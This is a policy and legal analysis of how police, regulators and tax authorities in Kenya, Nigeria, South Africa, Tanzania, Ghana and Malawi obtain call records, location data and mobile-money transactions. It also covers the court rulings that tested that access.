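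Finding a suspect's most frequent contact is the simplest form of link analysis, and an officer could do it with a spreadsheet. Akande's case shows how weak that inference can be, because a call record does not show whether a contact is a confidant or a printer. By his account, police held people in cells who would count as false positives in the earlier calculations. Nigerian law also forbids police to arrest one person in place of another, so detaining the contacts would be unlawful even if police had obtained the records properly.

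Police may have had more powerful tools. Akewushola traced budget lines for COBWEB, a police surveillance platform, including ₦4 billion in 2023 and ₦2.9 billion in each of the next two years. Ontrac Technologies received ₦2.62 billion in December 2023 to upgrade the platform. According to trade records, Ontrac then received 63 consignments of antenna modules, cables and other equipment from Signum Intelligence, a British firm. Signum sells IMSI catchers and systems that locate phones through SS7, the signalling network that operators use to exchange calls.

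An earlier payment was for a COBWEB "Data Analytical Server", the closest reference to analytics in the spending records. The budget line does not show what the server does, and antenna modules have many uses. The police have never published COBWEB's capabilities and did not answer the ICIR's questions. The purchase of COBWEB is well documented, but its use against these three men is only a possibility.

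Surveillance with the state's own equipment is easy to confuse with surveillance through operator records. The ICIR's *How Nigerian authorities used technology to tap calls, monitor journalists* describes the first kind. It reports that the administration of Nasir El-Rufai, governor of Kaduna State until 2023, budgeted for a device to locate kidnappers' phones and also used it to intercept journalists' calls. An operator would have no record of such surveillance.

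### South Africa: the operator as a witness

South African police rarely need the interception law to get call records. They use section 205 of the Criminal Procedure Act of 1977, which was written to make reluctant witnesses testify. According to Daily Maverick, the section came to cover phones by treating the operator as the witness and its records as the evidence. An operator that hands over the records beforehand does not have to appear in court.

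Hunter (2020), in *Cops and call records*, interviewed seven current and former investigators and two prosecutors, and describes the usual steps:

1. A detective swears an affidavit naming the number or mast, the dates and the case.
2. A prosecutor countersigns the application and a magistrate approves it.
3. A police technical unit sends the subpoena to the operator.
4. An employee there runs a search, which takes minutes, and returns a spreadsheet file.

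In South Africa, authorities can use Section 205 of the Criminal Procedure Act to obtain call data and bank statements when investigating any alleged offence, however minor. The interception law, RICA, is much stricter. It generally limits live interception to serious crimes and requires approval from a specially appointed judge. RICA also makes operators store call data for three years, about twelve times the 90 days that Safaricom has claimed in Kenya.

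Vodacom's answers to Hunter's information requests show how much more often police use the easier route.

| Year | Section 205 subpoenas to Vodacom | Orders to Vodacom for live interception of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 19,614 | 189 |
| 2016 | 18,594 | 178 |
| 2017 | 19,580 | 205 |
| 2018 | 22,690 | 230 |

The 2018 figures may be estimates, because Hunter dates the answers to 2018 and every number in them ends in zero. MTN received more subpoenas than Vodacom in the first three years. Adding the operators' totals gives about 1,000 subpoenas a week, but that is too high, because police may send one subpoena to several companies.

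Counting subpoenas understates the number of people affected. ITWeb reports that Vodacom's 18,594 subpoenas in 2016 covered 69,731 phone numbers, almost four each. The Right2Know Campaign, which collected the figures, estimated in *Stats reveal that cops are spying on 70,000+ mobile phones every year* that subpoenas cover at least 70,000 numbers a year nationally. Even that count can miss people, because a subpoena can name a mast instead of a number, which gives police the records of every phone that used it, possibly thousands.

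In 2016 a police officer used section 205 to obtain six months of the journalist Athandiwe Saba's call, text and location records by telling a magistrate that her numbers belonged to a housebreaking suspect. Hunter reports that the officer was apparently acting for a private investigator, whose client was a public official Saba had investigated. A prosecutor, the magistrate and at least one MTN employee handled the order, and none of them seems to have objected. Paul Scheepers, a former police intelligence captain who had moonlighted as a private investigator, was facing criminal charges in 2020 for allegedly taking the records of nearly 40 people, including senior police officers and lawyers, in the same way.

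In both cases a magistrate signed the order with only the officer's word for whose number it was. Checking the name against the subscriber record before approving the request would have exposed the lie about Saba.

The legal scholars du Toit and Watney (2026) are more confident in the procedure. Their review of the case law, *Balancing Law Enforcement Interests and Privacy Rights Under Section 205*, concludes that it can protect privacy if officers give full sworn reasons and magistrates examine them properly. They also cite a 2008 judgment that an accused person may challenge call records at trial, even though the operator holds them. That right does little to protect someone like Saba, who was never going to be on trial. Police leaders have defended section 205 in court as the less intrusive tool and argued that they cannot do without it.

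State agents also listened to the journalist Sam Sole's calls for at least six months. His case led to the Constitutional Court's ruling on bulk interception. But the case challenged RICA, so it did not affect section 205, which is a separate legal route.

South Africa has the best evidence that police do more than look up individual records. Hunter identifies i2 Analyst's Notebook as the tool most often cited in trials. This commercial software maps contacts from call records or bank statements, and about 1,500 officers had reportedly been trained to use it by 2017. In one prosecution over a series of cash-in-transit robberies, the state analysed 72,000 calls among 26 men in a single month.

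A former investigator at a state anti-corruption unit also told Hunter that police could compare mast records from several robberies to find phone numbers present at each, which is the co-movement method without a first suspect. He added that masts briefly hold data on phones that made no call, so a prompt search might identify an accomplice who called no one. But police capacity is uneven. Only one of 19 cable-theft detectives in a 2015 study had trained on the software, and station detectives told Hunter that they waited four months or more for records that elite units received the next day.

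### Tanzania: live tracking by hand

On 7 September 2017 gunmen shot and badly wounded Tundu Lissu, an opposition politician, at his home in Dodoma. Michael Clifford, a former London police officer, investigated misconduct for Millicom, the parent company of the operator Tigo. He looked into what Tigo had done before the attack. Millicom later dismissed him, and he sued in London. The Employment Tribunal's judgment in *Mr M Clifford v Millicom Services UK Limited*, published in March 2025, sets out the events largely from company emails.

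Clifford reported that Tigo had been giving the government Lissu's call data since 22 August. On 29 August the head of Tanzania's telecom regulator asked by phone for live tracking around the clock, with a location every 30 minutes. Tigo's systems could not do this automatically, so technical staff queried the network by hand and sent the results by WhatsApp. The interval later fell to five minutes, and three engineers worked in shifts. Tigo therefore supplied call data for about sixteen days before the shooting and live locations for about nine. The regulator had asked for the tracking to continue until 15 September.

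Tigo's technology chief warned Millicom's compliance staff on 30 August that the requests came without paperwork. The staff replied only on the day of the shooting, after he had written again. Tigo's legal director believed that the Cybercrimes Act obliged the company to answer, but outside lawyers advised two weeks after the attack that the regulator had no power to make such requests. The regulator also asked Tigo to delete the messages, but Millicom's investigators preserved them.

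Millicom conceded part of this. *Tanzania opposition asks telecoms firm to respond to data-sharing accusation*, a Reuters report in Daily Monitor, quotes the company's court filing, which says it had learned of concerns about a local politician's phone data "being passed to a government agency". Millicom said it had disciplined those involved and given its subsidiaries more training. The tribunal found that four managers received warnings. Millicom also accepted that Clifford had reported the live tracking to his superiors, though not necessarily every detail of his report. Pegg (2024), in *Tigo telecom accused of secretly passing on opposition politician’s mobile data*, wrote that Tigo did not deny the arrangement. Two days later, Maricha (2024), in *Tigo denies involvement after allegations of passing Lissu’s phone data to government*, reported a denial from the operator, which Millicom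 no longer owned.

None of this establishes that the gunmen used the data. Clifford accepted that he did not know whether the regulator had passed it to anyone, and his draft notes listed coincidence as one explanation. The tribunal dismissed all his claims and made no finding about who shot Lissu. Nobody has faced charges for the attack, which the president at the time condemned. In September 2024, Lissu said he had told his lawyer to sue Millicom and the government (The Citizen, *Why Lissu may sue government, telecom company*, 2024).

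Tigo's engineers tracked two phones even though the company had no tool for repeated live tracking, so Safaricom's statement about what its systems are designed to do is weak evidence of whether they could be used for tracking. In South Africa, RICA lets police ask operators for a phone's location in a life-threatening emergency, and Vodacom received 349 such requests in 2017.

### The four countries compared

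| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | Tanzania (contrast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route of access | Court order or police letter to Safaricom | Police request to the operator | Section 205 subpoena through a police technical unit | Phone calls from the regulator, answers by WhatsApp |
| Legal check | Court order expected; police skipped it in Mokaya's case | A senior officer's approval, by CPJ's reading | Prosecutor and magistrate, for any offence | None in practice |
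| Known targets | A student, murder suspects, a police officer | Journalists, activists and their contacts | Robbery and murder suspects; a journalist and police officers in the abuse cases | An opposition politician |
| Analytics beyond lookup | Call matrix in a murder trial (deployed); co-movement tool (prototype) | Choosing frequent contacts (alleged) | Link-analysis software (deployed); comparing masts (alleged) | None shown |

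No case in any of the four countries shows police using machine learning on operator records. The worst alleged harms needed very little technology. Tigo's engineers worked by hand, and Nigerian officers needed only a list of contacts. Better software would make such searches easier and allow more of them, but these cases give little reason to think that poor software protects anyone.

A magistrate's signature does not guarantee protection either, as Saba's case shows, but it does leave a document. The false order against her named the offence and the court. If Tigo had deleted the WhatsApp messages, nobody could have reconstructed the Tanzanian requests in the same way.

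### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Each case became public for reasons that have little to do with how common the practice is. The Nigerian cases involve journalists and activists who learned from their interrogators how police had found them and knew how to publicise it. CPJ looks for attacks on journalists, so its reports are unlikely to include other people's cases. Someone whose records police used in an ordinary theft case may never find out, and has no reason to call a reporter.

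The Tanzanian evidence is available because a dismissed employee could sue in Britain, and a settlement at any point might have kept all of it private. Millicom tried to keep Lissu's name, the shooting and any alleged link to the company out of public reports, citing confidentiality and the risk of harm to people. An earlier ruling in the case, the Employment Tribunal's *Mr M Clifford v Millicom Services UK Limited* (2024), shows that the dispute began in 2020 and went through two appeals before a judge refused Millicom's request.

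Discovery depended even more on luck in South Africa. Investigators came across Saba's records while looking into the official who had reportedly paid for them, and Scheepers was caught during an internal inquiry into his second job. Unlike the other countries, South Africa publishes a count of requests, but that is not enough to calculate a rate of abuse. Operators counted about 50,000 subpoenas in 2016, some of them more than once. If one bogus subpoena in 100 is discovered, Saba's case would imply about 100 that year, or one in 500 of all subpoenas. If one in 1,000 is discovered, it would imply about 1,000, or one in 50. Both discovery rates are guesses, and nothing in the public record shows which is closer.

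Telling people afterwards that police had obtained their records would help, because victims would recognise false orders. South Africa's police minister fought such a rule for interceptions, arguing that RICA could work only with a total ban on notification. All seven investigators Hunter interviewed disagreed. They thought notifying people whose call records police had taken would not harm investigations, if the notice could wait until a sensitive case was over.

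## Court rulings on network-wide monitoring in Kenya, Ghana, Malawi and South Africa

Most of the requests in the criminal and political cases concerned particular phone numbers, and the operator's staff had to answer them. Some governments have tried to remove that step by connecting state equipment to the operators' networks, so that data about every customer reaches the state without a request. They have usually given reasons other than policing. Kenya's regulator said it wanted to stop counterfeit phones, and those in Ghana and Malawi said they wanted to check what operators earned and how well their networks ran. South Africa's intelligence service intercepted communications in bulk on national security grounds.

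Judges in all four countries start from similar rules, because each constitution protects privacy but lets the state limit it. They ask four questions:

1. Does a law authorise this particular intrusion?
2. Does the intrusion serve a legitimate purpose?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive do the job?
4. Do safeguards prevent misuse of the data?

The state has to justify the intrusion on all four points. Article 24 of Kenya's constitution and section 36 of South Africa's list almost the same factors, including whether there is a less restrictive way to achieve the purpose. Kenyan judges also ask whether the people affected had a say.

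### Kenya's device management system

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, keeps a database of genuine IMEIs, the serial codes of handsets. In 2011 East African regulators and operators agreed to check phones against such lists. Kenya had cut off 1.89 million illegal handsets by the end of September 2012, according to the Court of Appeal of Kenya in *Communications Authority of Kenya v Okiya Omtata Okoiti* (2020).

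The Communications Authority told the court that counterfeiters then began copying IMEIs from genuine phones. A copied IMEI passes any check against a list, and blocking it cuts off the genuine phone too. The Authority also complained about *SIM boxes*, devices that hold many local SIM cards. A call from abroad travels to Kenya over the internet, and the box passes it on as a local call from one of its SIMs. Whoever runs the box avoids licence fees and the tax on incoming international calls. The mobile operator's records show only the local number, so nobody can trace the original caller. Rwanda's regulator had complained that boxes in Kenya were also costing Rwanda revenue.

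The Authority chose a device management system (DMS) to address both problems. Broadband Communications Networks and its Lebanese partner, Invigo Offshore, won the contract. The system was to link a central server at the Authority's Nairobi headquarters to the networks of Safaricom, Airtel and Telkom.

In October 2016 the Authority told the operators that it would collect their subscribers' IMEIs, SIM identities and phone numbers. It also wanted direct connections to each operator's register of handsets and to its home location register, which holds each SIM's details and tracks which part of the network is serving it. In a letter to Safaricom on 31 January 2017, the Authority added call data records to the list. A week later it asked Safaricom to let the contractor install the link at the company's data centre or switching room.

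Some of these requests fit the stated purpose well. If a hundred phones share one IMEI, each looks normal on its own, but a central system can detect the clones by linking that IMEI to a hundred SIMs, some on other networks. Call records could help find SIM boxes, because a SIM in a box typically makes many calls, receives few and never moves. But Safaricom's own fraud management system could check for that pattern and report the suspicious SIMs without handing over everyone else's call records.

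Francis Wangusi, then the Authority's director general, swore that access to the three identifiers would not give automatic access to call records. The contractor produced a letter in which the manufacturer said the system could not spy on calls, texts or mobile-money payments. Business Daily's *Regulator allowed to install mobile phone spying gadget* reports that years later the regulator was still denying that the DMS could reach phone records, location or mobile-money details. These denials are hard to reconcile with the January letter, which named call data records. Safaricom's lawyer told the judges that the tender had required a system that could locate a phone and reach call records and billing systems. He said the tax authority, the standards bureau and the police would have had access.

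In 2017, Safaricom fought the DMS as a threat to its customers' privacy. That same year, Privacy International reported that detectives were searching those customers' records from Safaricom's own offices. The Authority's lawyer complained that the activist who sued had got the letters he relied on from Safaricom, and asked the court to make the company pay costs.

### Two opposite rulings and a dismissal

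Justice John Mativo decided the activist Okiya Omtatah's petition in the High Court of Kenya's *Okoiti v Communication Authority of Kenya & 3 others* (2018). The Authority argued that the case was premature because nobody had agreed on the monitoring system's final design. Mativo replied that the constitution lets anyone sue over a *threatened* violation of rights, so Omtatah did not have to wait for the system to start.

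He then found against the Authority on each part of the test. Kenya's communications act lists the circumstances in which an operator may release subscribers' details, and the DMS matched none of them. Fighting counterfeits was not the Authority's job. Less intrusive means were also available. Because the counterfeit phones came from abroad, customs officers, the standards bureau and the police could stop them at the border, and operators could go on blocking blacklisted handsets. The Authority had consulted the operators but never their subscribers. Mativo prohibited the Authority from connecting the system to the networks to collect identifiers and call records.

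In his reasoning on necessity, Mativo cited the 1.89 million handsets blocked in 2012 as proof that the old method was enough, but he did not explain how an operator should identify a cloned phone. Blocking worked in 2012 because the illegal phones had invalid codes, and the Authority's whole case was that cloning had defeated that method.

Mativo was more perceptive about why call records matter when software can search them. He quoted a passage that compares them to a private investigator following a person at all times, and adds that computers can search such data for patterns faster than they can search the content of messages. He attributed the passage to a decision of the European Court of Human Rights, but that court did not rule on the case until September 2018, five months after his judgment. The passage must therefore have come from one side's argument, and it lacked the authority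 he gave it. The point itself is sound, and the experiments on location and calling patterns support it.

The Court of Appeal reversed Mativo's ruling on 24 April 2020. Its three judges called Omtatah's petition "slovenly drawn" and rejected its newspaper cuttings as hearsay, though they accepted that the Authority's letters to Safaricom gave the case a real foundation. They held that the Authority was acting within its mandate and that Mativo had paid too little attention to cloning and SIM boxes. They found that the Authority had asked for access in order to configure the system, that consultations were still going on, and that there was no credible evidence that it meant to spy.

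The courts disagreed mainly about what a challenger has to prove. Mativo asked what data the system would reach and which law allowed it. The appeal judges asked for evidence that the Authority intended to misuse the data, which a member of the public could hardly have before the system existed. They also did not explain why configuring the DMS required call records. Their ruling seems stronger on timing, because the High Court's interim order had stopped the project while Safaricom was still asking to discuss another design. The Authority had a real problem to solve and lost the chance to offer a narrower system.

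The judges still required the Authority to finish consulting the operators, complete technical and consumer guidelines, and put those guidelines to the public. They did not work through the four-part test or apply the Data Protection Act, which Parliament had passed five months earlier. CIPIT's *Unpacking the Device Management System (DMS) Judgement* notes that the dispute began before Kenya had a data protection act. Any revival of the project would have to comply with the Act.

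The Law Society of Kenya, which had not taken part in the earlier hearings, appealed. On 21 April 2023 the Supreme Court of Kenya dismissed the appeal in *Law Society of Kenya v Communications Authority of Kenya* because the society was not a proper party. The judges held that the right to appeal belongs to someone who has lost in the Court of Appeal, not to "any passer-by" unhappy with the result, even in a case of public interest. Omtatah had been a party from the beginning, but he had filed only a cross-appeal, which failed along with the main appeal. The judges ordered the society to pay costs and did not address whether the DMS would breach privacy.

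That June the society took its complaint to the East African Court of Justice (Muthoni, 2023, *LSK seeks Arusha's help in case over gadget that snoops on calls*). It accused the Supreme Court of violating Kenyan law and the treaty that binds the region's states.

Press coverage overstated these rulings. In a statement reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the regulator objected to a headline announcing that the state had a green light to tap calls. The complaint was fair, since no judge had authorised tapping, but no Kenyan court has approved the connection to call records either. The contractor said in March 2017 that the hardware had reached the Authority's premises. There is no public evidence that it went into service on the operators' networks, so it is a prototype on the scale used for the police tools.

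### Registering every new handset

The Authority tried another approach on 24 October 2024, with a notice requiring importers and assemblers to give the IMEI of every new phone to the Kenya Revenue Authority so that officials could check whether tax had been paid on it. From 1 January 2025, operators would connect a new phone only if its IMEI appeared on a whitelist of compliant devices. Phones already on the networks by the end of October 2024 were exempt. On 5 November the revenue authority published its own notice, which also told travellers to declare the IMEIs of phones they meant to use in Kenya.

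A whitelist must contain every phone an operator may accept, unlike the blacklist used in 2012, which named only the phones it had to refuse. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates on the constitution, challenged both notices. It argued that a master list of handsets was a building block for mass surveillance, and that the existing blacklist already dealt with stolen phones.

The government's reply was stronger than it had been over the DMS. It said that an IMEI identifies a device, and that only an operator can connect that device to a person. Importers would submit the codes before anyone had bought the phones, so a customs database of unsold handsets would reveal nothing about anyone. But a traveller's declaration links a name to a code from the start. The notices also did not say whether operators would check phones against a downloaded copy of the whitelist or query a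 government server when each phone connected. The state would learn nothing more from operators checking a downloaded copy, but queries would give it a log of when every new handset joined a network.

In *Katiba Institute v Communications Authority of Kenya & 2 others* (2025), Justice Chacha Mwita of the High Court of Kenya struck down both notices on 18 July 2025. He held that an IMEI becomes personal data once someone buys the phone and connects it, because it can then be linked to a phone number, calls and a location. The Communications Authority cited no legal provision in its notice. The revenue authority cited a general list of restricted imports and promised that guidelines would follow "in due course", which Mwita took as an admission that no rules for handling the data existed. He also rejected the argument that the appeal ruling on the DMS had already settled the matter.

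The missing legal basis was enough to decide the case. Mwita's broader prediction is less convincing. He wrote that control of these codes would probably let the state dominate citizens completely and know about everything they did on their phones, but to do that the state would also need the operators' records, which the notices did not ask for.

The Communications Authority has appealed. According to Nation's *Communications Authority appeals quashing of directive to submit mobile phone IMEI numbers*, it argues that the notice had a lawful basis and that Mwita speculated about what happens to the codes after a sale, although no operator had taken part in the case. The second argument has some merit, but the Authority had told operators to check each phone before connecting it and could have described how the check would work. The Kenyan press does not appear to have reported a decision.

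In July 2026 the Authority announced that anyone importing and wholesaling communications equipment must first obtain a distributor's licence, allAfrica reported. This requirement resembles the border controls that Mativo suggested in 2018, and it collects no data from phone users.

### Ghana: from revenue checks to contact tracing

At the end of 2017, Ghana's government hired the company KelniGVG to build a "common platform" connected to the operators' networks. The state had been taxing operators on the traffic and revenue they reported themselves. The platform would give officials an independent count of calls and help them detect SIM boxes and measure mobile-money activity. Ghanaian critics objected to the price, widely reported as $89 million, and pointed out that the state was already paying other contractors for similar work.

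Two citizens argued in the High Court in 2018 that a connection to the operators' equipment could expose the content and details of their communications. The government answered that the platform measured traffic for tax purposes and that the law prohibited monitoring equipment from recording content. The court refused to suspend the project while the case continued. The ban on recording content addressed the smaller part of the privacy problem, because an independent count of calls can be built from records of who called whom.

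In March 2020, President Nana Akufo-Addo signed an instrument ordering operators to make data available through the same common platform. It covered callers' and recipients' numbers, handset codes, mast locations, and merchant codes, which identify the businesses that receive mobile-money payments. The declared purpose, new for the platform, was to trace people who might have been exposed to Covid-19. A merchant code can help with that because, like an M-Pesa agent's number, it shows where a customer was.

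Francis Kwarteng Arthur, a lawyer, sued the state, the telecom regulator, KelniGVG and his mobile operators. The President had relied on a section of the Electronic Communications Act that lets him order operators to supply user information to aid law enforcement or national security. Contact tracing was neither, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. If national security covered epidemics, as the government could argue, the President could order operators to hand over every customer's records in almost any crisis.

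In 2021 the High Court in Accra held in *Francis Kwarteng Arthur v Ghana Telecommunications Company* that collecting Arthur's data under the instrument violated his right to privacy, and it ordered the collection to stop. The ruling concerned the emergency use of the platform and left the revenue system in place.

The events in Ghana are the best argument against the Kenyan appeal judges' demand for evidence of an intention to spy. Ghana bought a revenue system in 2017, and nobody needed to have planned contact tracing at the time. Once the connection existed, a single legal instrument was enough to change what the state used it for. Better-drafted limits on the system's purpose might have prevented this, but a court can insist on such limits only if it examines the system before an emergency.

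### Malawi's "spy machine"

Malawi had already been through a similar dispute. Around 2011 its telecom regulator, MACRA, bought a system called the Consolidated ICT Regulatory Management System. MACRA planned to connect it to the operators' networks to check service quality and verify revenue. Malawians called it the "spy machine" because the data would include call records. MACRA denied that it would listen to anyone.

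Two citizens, Hophmally Makande and Eric Sabwera, obtained an injunction in 2011 that kept the system off the networks for years. The Supreme Court of Appeal eventually ruled for MACRA and allowed the system to go ahead. As in Kenya, a lower court stopped a system because of the data it could reach, and a higher court let the regulator continue because it had a genuine regulatory purpose.

MACRA had a reasonable purpose, and customers benefit if someone other than the operator measures dropped calls. Its choice of data is harder to defend, because an inspector can measure dropped calls without a list of who called whom, either by making test calls or by using network counters, which record how many calls each mast carried and how many failed.

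### South Africa's ruling on bulk interception

The South African case dealt with more powerful surveillance. The investigative journalism centre amaBhungane and its journalist Sam Sole, whose calls state agents had recorded, challenged both targeted interception under RICA, the interception law, and bulk interception by the National Communications Centre, a state intelligence facility. The state said the centre tapped signals crossing the country's borders, in some cases from undersea cables, and screened them for key words and phrases. Much of this traffic could involve South Africans, since an email between two people in Johannesburg may pass through a server abroad.

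In *amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism v Minister of Justice* (2021), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that bulk interception was unlawful because no statute authorised it. The state relied on a law that gave the intelligence services the general task of gathering and analysing intelligence. Justice Mbuyiseli Madlanga, writing for the majority, held that this broad task did not authorise so deep an intrusion. Parliament could still pass a law permitting bulk interception, and judges could then test that law for necessity and safeguards.

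For RICA, which did have a clear legal basis, the safeguards decided the outcome. The court found five faults:

- The law did not do enough to secure the independence of the judge who approved interceptions.
- Nobody told the targets afterwards.
- The judge heard only the state's side, and nothing made up for this.
- The rules on copying, sharing, storing and destroying the data were inadequate.
- Lawyers and journalists had no special protection for their clients and sources.

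The court rejected the police minister's case for permanent secrecy, because notifying a target after an investigation has ended need not damage it. Until Parliament fixed the law, the state would have to notify the target within 90 days of the interception order expiring. A judge could postpone notification by up to 90 days at a time, for a total of no more than two years. The rule gives people in Sole's position a chance to complain, but it doesn't cover section 205 subpoenas for call records.

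The court gave Parliament 36 months, which ran out in February 2024. Parliament passed an amendment bill, but President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back because he doubted it was constitutional. A separate law, the General Intelligence Laws Amendment Act, covers bulk interception. Ramaphosa signed it in March 2025, but it needed a further proclamation to take effect. The act gives the practice the basis in statute it had lacked and requires a judge's approval. This meets the objection that decided the 2021 case, but leaves open whether screening everyone's cross-border traffic is necessary, and whether one judge who hears only from the intelligence service can control the practice.

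### Real losses, and how much data it takes to stop them

Governments have a good argument in these cases. Counterfeit phones and SIM boxes deprive manufacturers, honest importers and the treasury of revenue, and a tax based on operators' own figures encourages under-reporting. The companies that object to monitoring may be protecting their own money as well as their customers' privacy. A regulator that sees only what operators choose to show it is in a weak position, especially where one company is as dominant as Safaricom.

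The Kenyan appeal judges gave this argument the most weight. They treated the cloning and SIM-box problems as undisputed but gave no estimate of the money lost, which would have helped them judge whether the intrusion was proportionate. Mativo accepted that illegal phones existed and held that other agencies could deal with them. Mwita ruled on the lack of a legal basis and did not question the aim of collecting tax.

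| Ruling | Basis in law | Purpose | Necessity | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, High Court, 2018 (DMS) | None | Outside the regulator's mandate | Less intrusive means existed | No consultation of subscribers |
| Kenya, Court of Appeal, 2020 (DMS) | General regulatory mandate was enough | Legitimate | Not decided | Guidelines to follow, after public participation |
| Kenya, High Court, 2025 (handset codes) | None shown | Not decisive | State had not shown it | No guidelines existed |
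| South Africa, Constitutional Court, 2021 (bulk interception) | None | National security, not decisive | Not decided | Not reached |
| South Africa, Constitutional Court, 2021 (RICA) | Yes | Legitimate | Notice after the event would not defeat the purpose | Inadequate in five respects |

The courts differ most clearly on whether a law must specifically allow the intrusion. The South African judges and Mwita required such a law, while Kenya's appeal judges accepted the regulator's general duties as sufficient. The South African approach is safer for subscribers, because Parliament has to debate a specific power in public and a court can then read its limits. It is also slower, and Kenya's regulator could fairly object that fraud continues while legislation is pending.

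None of the courts that ruled on the revenue and handset systems determined the minimum data needed for each purpose. That analysis shows that the governments rarely needed a standing connection to everyone's records to achieve their aims.

| Purpose | Data that would probably be enough | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking stolen phones | A shared list of their IMEIs | Operators |
| Finding cloned phones | Pairs of IMEI and SIM identity from all networks, with the SIM identities in code | A central system, with no names or calls |
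| Finding SIM boxes | Each SIM's calling pattern | Operators, which report suspicious SIMs |
| Checking tax on calls | Total minutes and revenue, plus audits of sample records | The tax authority |
| Measuring service quality | Counts of failed calls at each mast, plus test calls | The regulator |
| Tracing contacts in an epidemic | Individuals' locations and contacts | Health officials, for a limited time |

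The regulator's strongest argument for a central system is that it could detect cloned phones, since no operator can see a copy using a rival's network. Even for this purpose, the regulator would need only the pairs of codes, not the calls. Sample records for a tax audit carry more risk, because people can still be re-identified after their phone numbers are replaced with codes. An auditor could reduce that risk by examining the samples on the operator's premises and taking away only the totals.

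Contact tracing is the exception, because it requires knowing where individuals have been. That makes a specific law with an end date more important, but Ghana's instrument relied on a power written for other purposes.

The same choice between totals and individual records is more pressing for mobile money, because tax authorities now want to read individual transactions.

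## Laws and official plans for reading mobile-money transactions

The Kenyan state can lawfully obtain mobile-money records through a tax demand, a company's report of a suspicious transaction, central-bank supervision or a court order. The first three do not require a judge's approval. The Treasury has spent three years trying to expand access through tax demands, and Parliament has rejected most of its proposals.

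### How the records reach the state

Under section 59 of the Tax Procedures Act, the Commissioner, who heads the Kenya Revenue Authority (KRA), can require any person by written notice to produce documents about anyone's tax liability. *Section 59*, an unofficial online copy of the provision, does not require a court order, and the power overrides contractual duties of confidentiality. Officers examining a financial institution's documents may copy them but not remove them, and may use the information only for tax purposes. Those limits protect M-Pesa customers only if the company running M-Pesa counts as a financial institution under the Act.

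Section 59A lets KRA order a business with a turnover above KSh 5 million to connect its tax software to the authority's system and continuously send detailed transaction data. But subsection (1B) bars KRA from demanding trade secrets or "private or personal data held on behalf of customers". Together the two sections appear to let KRA ask Safaricom about Wanjiru, the salon owner, but not connect its system to the ledger that holds everyone's payments.

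Kenya's Proceeds of Crime and Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2009 requires banks and mobile-money providers to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Reporting Centre, a state agency. These include large and unusual payments, as well as small, regular ones with no obvious economic or lawful purpose. The Centre analyses the reports and can pass them to the police or intelligence agencies. No judge approves a report, and a company that warns the customer commits an offence. Providers must also keep transaction records for at least seven years. Safaricom told the High Court that it keeps call data for 90 days, so an investigator could reconstruct a customer's payments long after the call records were gone.

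The Central Bank licenses and inspects payment companies under the National Payment System Act of 2011. It mostly needs totals, although an inspector checking a company's books may look at individual accounts. Police investigating a crime need a magistrate's warrant. They commonly seek one under section 180 of the Evidence Act, which covers the inspection of bank accounts, and the search-warrant section of the Criminal Procedure Code.

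Ghana and Nigeria have much the same four routes.

| Route | Kenya | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Written notice, Tax Procedures Act | Written notice, Revenue Administration Act 2016 | Notices, plus regular returns on customers with large turnover, Nigeria Tax Administration Act 2025 |
| Suspicious transactions | Financial Reporting Centre | Financial Intelligence Centre, Anti-Money Laundering Act 2020 | Nigerian Financial Intelligence Unit, Money Laundering (Prevention and Prohibition) Act 2022 |
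| Supervision | Central Bank of Kenya | Bank of Ghana, Payment Systems and Services Act 2019 | Central Bank of Nigeria |
| Criminal investigation | Magistrate's warrant | Court order | Court order, including orders to freeze accounts |

Nigeria requires more reporting that doesn't depend on suspicion. Financial companies must report any single transfer above ₦5 million by an individual or ₦10 million by a company. But fintech firms run much of Nigeria's mobile money, so a single company there is less likely than Safaricom to hold both a person's call and payment records.

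Ghana went furthest in collecting tax as part of the payment. A levy introduced in May 2022 and repealed in 2025 applied to electronic transfers above GH¢100 a day. To apply this daily threshold, software had to add up each person's transfers, so collecting the levy meant processing individual records. Ghana had already demanded merchant codes from mobile-money payments for contact tracing during the pandemic.

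### Three Finance Bills

The Treasury's campaign began with a draft strategy for 2024/25 to 2026/27. Kombo (2023), in *Taxman to be Exempted From Data Protection Act Provisions*, reported that the strategy proposed an exemption to make it easier for the Kenya Revenue Authority (KRA) to get information from telecom companies and banks.

According to CIPIT, Clause 63 of the Finance Bill 2024 would have exempted disclosures necessary for assessing, enforcing or collecting tax from the Data Protection Act. The Act already exempted disclosures required by a written law or a court order. Under Clause 63, a company could have handed over records whenever they were necessary for these tax purposes, even if no law or court order required it.

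Amnesty International Kenya and ARTICLE 19 accepted that data protection laws may have exemptions but argued that these must satisfy the constitution's test for limiting rights (*Memorandum on Data Protection Act Amendment in the Finance Bill 2024*, 2024). The national chamber of commerce told MPs that KRA's existing practice of getting court orders worked well, according to CIO Africa's *Finance Committee Drops Controversial Clause on Data Access*. The finance committee doubted that the clause was constitutional (Murimi, *Finance committee opposes KRA’s access to personal data*, 2024) and dropped it. President Ruto later withdrew the whole bill after the protests of June 2024.

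That December, Parliament let KRA connect to business systems and, in the same amendment, added to section 59A the ban on demanding customers' personal data. The Finance Bill 2025 would have deleted the ban but kept the connections. TechCabal pointed out that this would have opened mobile-money and bank transactions to KRA. The Law Society and the audit firm KPMG objected that the change would weaken taxpayers' right to due process, according to *What you need to know about the privacy of your data* (Ledama, 2025).

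The committee rejected the deletion in June 2025. Capital Business' *Parliament rejects KRA's proposal to access taxpayers' data* (2025) reports that the committee found the measure unnecessary and possibly unconstitutional, partly because section 60 already gave KRA access under a court warrant, according to *MPs reject proposal to give KRA access private data* (Thiong'o and Githinji, 2025). The committee and the chamber of commerce both described KRA's access as depending on court orders, but the statute also lets KRA use section 59, which requires only a written notice.

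In 2026 the Treasury focused on how KRA could use data. TechTrendsKE's *KRA Moves to Deepen Access to Taxpayer Data Under Finance Bill 2026* (2026) describes provisions for calculating tax from digital systems, employers' filings, invoices, audits and third-party reports. Bankers, lawyers and the four largest audit firms opposed the bill. The Standard reported that the Commissioner could rely on mobile-money records to undo a tax-avoidance scheme. The Treasury replied that nothing in the bill gave tax authorities access to personal mobile-money data, according to the news site Nairobi Leo.

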